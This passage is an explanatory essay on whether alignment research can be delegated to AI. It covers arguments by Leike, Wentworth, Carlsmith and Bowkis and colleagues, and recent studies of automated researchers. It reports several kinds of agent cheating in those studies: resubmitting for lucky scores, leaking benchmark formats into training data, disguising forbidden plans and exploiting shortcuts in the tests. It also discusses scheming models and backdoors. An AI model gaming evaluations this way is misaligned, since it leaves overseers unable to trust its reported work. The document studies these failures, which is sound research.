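In one of Spizzirri's examples, which is harder to answer, an assistant builds a warm relationship with its users, who then agree to things they would otherwise have refused. No one has forced them, and they have explicitly consented. Similarly, the man with cancer might spend weeks learning about his options from an AI and end up agreeing with its prediction. If its explanations led him to agree, his agreement is not an independent check on the prediction. A second opinion from someone who had not seen the AI's advice would be a better check.

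## Alignment research done by AI

*Alignment research* is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its hardest questions may be too difficult for the people who need the answers, so some of them hope to delegate the research to AI and judge the results. The man with cancer can get a second opinion from a doctor who has treated patients like him, but nobody has comparable experience of keeping an AI system safe when it is far more capable than its developers.

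### Judging research instead of producing it

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, defended this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He thought people only had to build an AI system that could make more progress on alignment than they could, then evaluate its work, which he called "a lot easier" than producing it. He also thought the system would not need internet access, a lasting memory or goals of its own, and that people could discard anything they were unable to evaluate rigorously. AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team OpenAI soon formed to pursue this idea. Led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the team planned to build a human-level automated researcher and use it to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years.

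Leike gave everyday examples of work that is easier to evaluate than to do. People can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and a company can judge an employee's work in far less time than the work takes. He thought research fit this pattern too. A paper for NeurIPS, a large AI conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong.

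He also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. If code might be malicious and nobody dares to run it, rewriting it could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. Someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in an AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who didn't know about this technique would read the training code and find nothing wrong.

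Leike defended his principle by arguing that if people could judge alignment research only if they could also produce it, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. But people judging a colleague's paper also rely on what they know about the colleague. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that they often have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so its work may need closer checking than a person's.

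### Seven perpendicular lines

Wentworth replied in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He began with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. At most two lines on a sheet of paper can be perpendicular to each other, and a line in green ink isn't red. The expert explains that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

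Wentworth thinks that people who ask AI to solve alignment would be in the position of a client hiring an expert. They would not know what they needed, which questions to ask, or which requests made sense. A well-meaning expert might ignore the incoherent requests and do the right thing, but might also misjudge what the client wanted. A less scrupulous one could deliver something that looked right and hide the problems.

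The client would also misunderstand the answers. In Wentworth's example, someone asks GPT-3, an early language model, whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model predicts what text would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague inspects its internal workings and confirms that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expected at least 30% of people who want to delegate alignment to spot this mistake, but he thought real ones would be subtler.

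Choosing a better expert doesn't solve the problem because, as Graham argued about designers, people who can't judge the work can't tell which expert is better. The same is true with AI, where the client chooses which behaviour to prompt or reward instead of whom to hire. If raters can't tell expert alignment research from confident nonsense, they can't train a model to produce one rather than the other.

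Finally, the client would not notice the failure. People fix most bad work by seeing what went wrong and trying again, but they cannot do this if nothing seems to have gone wrong. Wentworth therefore expects the main bottleneck to be the client's ignorance rather than any lack of skill in the AI. Making the AI a better researcher, or having several copies of it work together, would do little to solve this problem.

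He considered better interfaces as a partial remedy. He recalled a story in which pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they landed because its lever was identical to the one beside it. Adding a small rubber wheel to the lever fixed the problem. But an interface designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, and so would need to understand alignment or work closely with someone who did.

Wentworth's preferred remedy is for people who hope to delegate alignment to study it themselves first, concentrating on the difficulties that arise only with AI much smarter than people. They probably won't become real experts in time, but he thinks partial knowledge usually helps. It can also backfire, as it did for the computer-shop customers who paid more after bringing in a wrong diagnosis. He blames overconfidence for most such cases.

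### People outsource all the time

Commenters objected that the argument proves too much, since most office jobs consist of delegated mental work. One pointed out that John F. Kennedy could have offered $500 million for a Moon landing without knowing how to build a rocket, because anyone can see whether astronauts land and come home. The same commenter thought the client in the sketch would probably recognise a drawing she liked, so the expert should have shown her some drawings.

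Wentworth answered that delegation to strangers mostly works when the product is standardised and other experts can tell when an expert makes a mistake, as in medicine, but that customers with unusual needs often do badly. His uncle, who works in the septic business, paid for a simple app to track his customers, and it turned out a mess. Another commenter replied that non-programmers can see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed but said his uncle could not tell which developers were competent, and could not afford to keep buying apps until he found a competent developer.

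By the end, Wentworth and the commenter who had mentioned the Moon landing agreed that a non-expert can delegate an unusual task if she can verify the result, and that nobody yet has a comparable test for whether a very capable AI is aligned. They still disagreed about how to get one. The commenter suggested that AI could help by proposing tests and looking for flaws in them. Wentworth compared this to a client who hires someone to check the plan for checking the lines, when she would do better to draw some herself.

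A later review of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* defends Leike's principle more generally, on the grounds that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If that were mostly false, the reviewer argues, no one could ever persuade others with a correct argument. The reviewer thinks delegation could be useful to a cautious developer who takes one step at a time, reflects at length on each proposal and has strong safeguards against deception. But a reckless company might ask its own AI about safety and carry out whatever reckless plan it proposed.

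New ideas may be easy to understand only after people have learned what to look for. In a discussion of Leike's plan, one commenter guessed that designing the standard cipher AES took about a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to recognise good ciphers. Another insisted that recognising a good cipher, or a good attack on one, was still easier than inventing it. Both could be right, since someone reviewing alignment research might find each new idea easier to judge than to produce, yet need years of research before she could judge any of them.

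### Convincing and wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, look at how the plan could fail even if the AI never tries to sabotage it. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute. In their model, people and copies of Agent N study how to align its more capable successor, Agent N+1. The final product is an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of

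P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence),

where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as high, meaning that agents rated 99% safe should turn out safe 99% of the time. Errors can also build up along the chain. If each assessment had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row were right would be only about 60%.

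If the research failed to find a solution, people would know. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong.

Research tasks can be divided into *crisp* ones, which have clear criteria of success, and *fuzzy* ones, which don't. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are crisp. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is fuzzy, since nobody can say exactly what makes the answer right, but people do it reliably. On a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, human judgement is also systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for example, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, though there was no good evidence for it.

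Experiments can expose mistakes in physics, but alignment researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm just to see what it does. They have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the system they care about. Even tasks that seem well defined require many such judgements. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret ambiguous responses.

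Errors can arise within a single piece of research, for instance when an agent draws too strong a conclusion from an honesty test, or when people or agents combine results that are individually sound. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest Agent N+1 is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI behaviour arises.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the agent is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and ten papers each report a test that a safe agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes every test. The probability of scheming after ten passes is then about 9%,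 and ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

Human researchers make both kinds of error, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors would be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers may not look for them. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name.

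The third reason is that copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their errors, whereas human scientists are more varied. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush and have trouble seeing how one result depends on another. Lastly, the solution for aligning a superintelligent system may depend on concepts that people cannot understand, in which case even the most careful reviewers could not find a mistake.

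Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents for this work. One is to train them on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and might then be good at designing a test that reveals whether a model is honest. But someone who cannot judge the harder task cannot directly measure whether the skill has carried over.

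The other way is *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. Debate and similar methods split a hard question into smaller ones, but some of those will also be fuzzy, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods don't deal well with correlated evidence. In prover-estimator debate, one side does have to say how the probabilities of different claims are related, but the method's guarantee covers only arguments that can survive a few errors.

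They propose testing both approaches on questions that only experts can judge, or on finished research projects too recent for the model to have learned about. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another try to find them with AI help.

### Which research to hand over first

Carlsmith is more hopeful, partly because he thinks some alignment research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. He distinguishes three kinds.

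| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | By a score | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | By experiments and the predictions they test, sometimes with mathematics | Finding out how a model's internal workings produce an answer |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Deciding whether a safety plan that nobody can yet test would work |

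He argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science but a weak one with conceptual questions, as persistent disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. He would therefore automate experimental work first. AI agents could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, how training carries over to new tasks, and how to detect scheming. The results would help people decide how far to trust AI with conceptual research.

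Developers might trust an AI system's work on tasks they cannot check if they understood how its behaviour carries over from tasks they can check. They could then judge the process that produced the work as well as the work itself, much as someone who cannot check a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of who wrote it. Carlsmith notes that the AI need only match top human researchers at first, and checking work at that level should be much easier than checking superhuman work.

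Carlsmith's order of work makes sense, but someone still has to combine many different results into one estimate of risk. He accepts that this makes any adequate case for an AI's safety partly conceptual. He expects people to manage it for the first automated researchers without much AI help. Bowkis and colleagues worry about later stages, when agents write more of the assessment themselves.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies face similar problems when they automate other work. Flattery and cheating also spoil AI research that aims only to make systems more capable, so companies have good commercial reasons to fix them. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives a reason this may not be enough. Feedback that is both direct and safe is often hard to get. A drug company can safely test a drug on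 cells in a dish, but the results may not predict what happens in people. Testing it on patients gives direct feedback, but they may die.

Developers can teach an AI commercial skills in stages. They could train it to make money with a pretend trading account, then with a real one, and eventually to increase the value of a whole company. Failures cost more at each stage, but a company can survive many of them and learn from them. Alignment may have no such stages, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and adjust the training. Such a task is *unsafe to verify*. People might know what result they wanted and still have no acceptable way to find out whether they had got it.

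The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually. One commenter on the note pointed out that progress has been fast but continuous, with small gaps between models, so researchers may learn a good deal about the next model from tests on the current one. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of how this inference could fail. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every earlier paper that had assumed this was impossible could become unreliable at once.

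### What automated researchers have achieved

AI agents can already do alignment research when success can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small language models, including flattery, deception and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one chip.

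People chose and checked the benchmarks that served as the specification. Each fault had three to five of them, and the score on each was the share of the remaining room for improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 would earn 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

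The top-scoring method for each of the ten faults beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues picked for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks mattered because methods that agents developed against only one did not generalize.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

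Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison. The agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers could not revise the ideas they submitted. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so its score overstates its quality. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the top score would on average be about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues conclude that people could choose what to measure, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves.

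That division of labour leaves the specification to people, and even these careful benchmarks missed a likely side effect. For all ten faults, the winning methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was small enough to be chance, so the methods passed the check on general abilities, but ten drops out of ten are probably not chance. Chen and colleagues report this and add that the methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure.

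Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, they reran the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, they copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. One repeat run reached the top three for its fault, but no cheating attempt became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the chain of successors that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They asked a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 had brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this same audit, so the 65% may overstate how well its training would work elsewhere.

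Agents cheated in more inventive ways in Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), where they had to improve the training of a strong model on a weaker model's labels. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weaker model and told the strong model to pick that answer. On a programming task, another agent ran the code it was supposed to judge to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues report that agents also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which models' solutions were more often right.

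These tricks achieved the high score that was literally requested but revealed nothing about how to supervise a stronger model. The researchers caught and disqualified them, but had already worked hard to make the tests difficult to exploit. Limiting how often agents could check their score suppressed the cheating only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours. The legitimate methods were partly successful on other tasks. The best one, developed on chatbot preferences, recovered 94% of the performance gap in mathematics and 47% in programming, while the second best made programming performance worse. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in research could move from having ideas to evaluating them, and warned of an "alien science" that people could no longer check.

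Even experts find it hard to evaluate research ideas. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI system. Their first judgements of which proposal was better matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After pairs of researchers discussed their differences, agreement rose to 68% on judgements in which they felt strong confidence.

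Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs in which one researcher clearly and confidently preferred one proposal. Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77% of the time, while AI models scored between 41% and 60%. Some models' answers changed considerably when the two proposals were swapped. The test measures whether a model shares experts' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. Still, the low initial agreement is evidence that people can't easily pick out the best of a thousand AI-generated plans.

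Agents can also go wrong when a task has no clear measure of success. One team asked agents to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting the opinions of Anthropic's model Claude. AI judges gave each version a score, which the team knew was a noisy and imperfect measure of what it wanted. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had noticed that the same text could score 3.0 or 5.75, so they kept resubmitting it, hoping for a lucky score. When the researchers asked them to try something new, they made a slightly larger edit and then went back to resubmitting. The team thought that deciding the conclusion in advance might have encouraged this behaviour.

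### Solvable but not solved

Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that he was more optimistic than ever. Models had become much better behaved during 2025 by Anthropic's main measure, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third judges the result. Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the records of model behaviour. He thought a human-level automated researcher was in sight.

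He also admitted that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025, and that automated alignment research is itself such a task. As a workaround, he proposed giving agents the parts of the research that people can measure. For the rest, people could write a scoring guide and revise it whenever agents found a way to exploit it. Agents with poor judgement could also try many ideas, keep the interesting results and repeat those experiments several times. Eventually people would need an AI researcher that they trusted more than themselves, but it would only have to be about as capable as they are, and they could still read its work.

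One reader doubted that a measurable score was enough, writing that the performance gap a student model recovers is easy to calculate but probably does not reflect the hard problem it is meant to represent. The failed transfer to Anthropic's production training gives this some support, though it was a single trial of one method. Others are optimistic for different reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that the existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, so his estimate depends on people's effort as well as on whether a solution exists.

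Another reader argued that Leike was wrong about where the danger lies. Science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, the reader said, and research by copies of one model would lose that protection. The reader added that people can't simply check the fuzzy parts, because an agent makes small judgements throughout its work, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention. Leike replied that most of these judgements don't matter much, and that for some time people will still review the important results and can correct shared errors when they find them. How well this works depends on the reviewers. In Baig and colleagues' study, reviewers rarely agreed much more often than chance until they had talked to each other.
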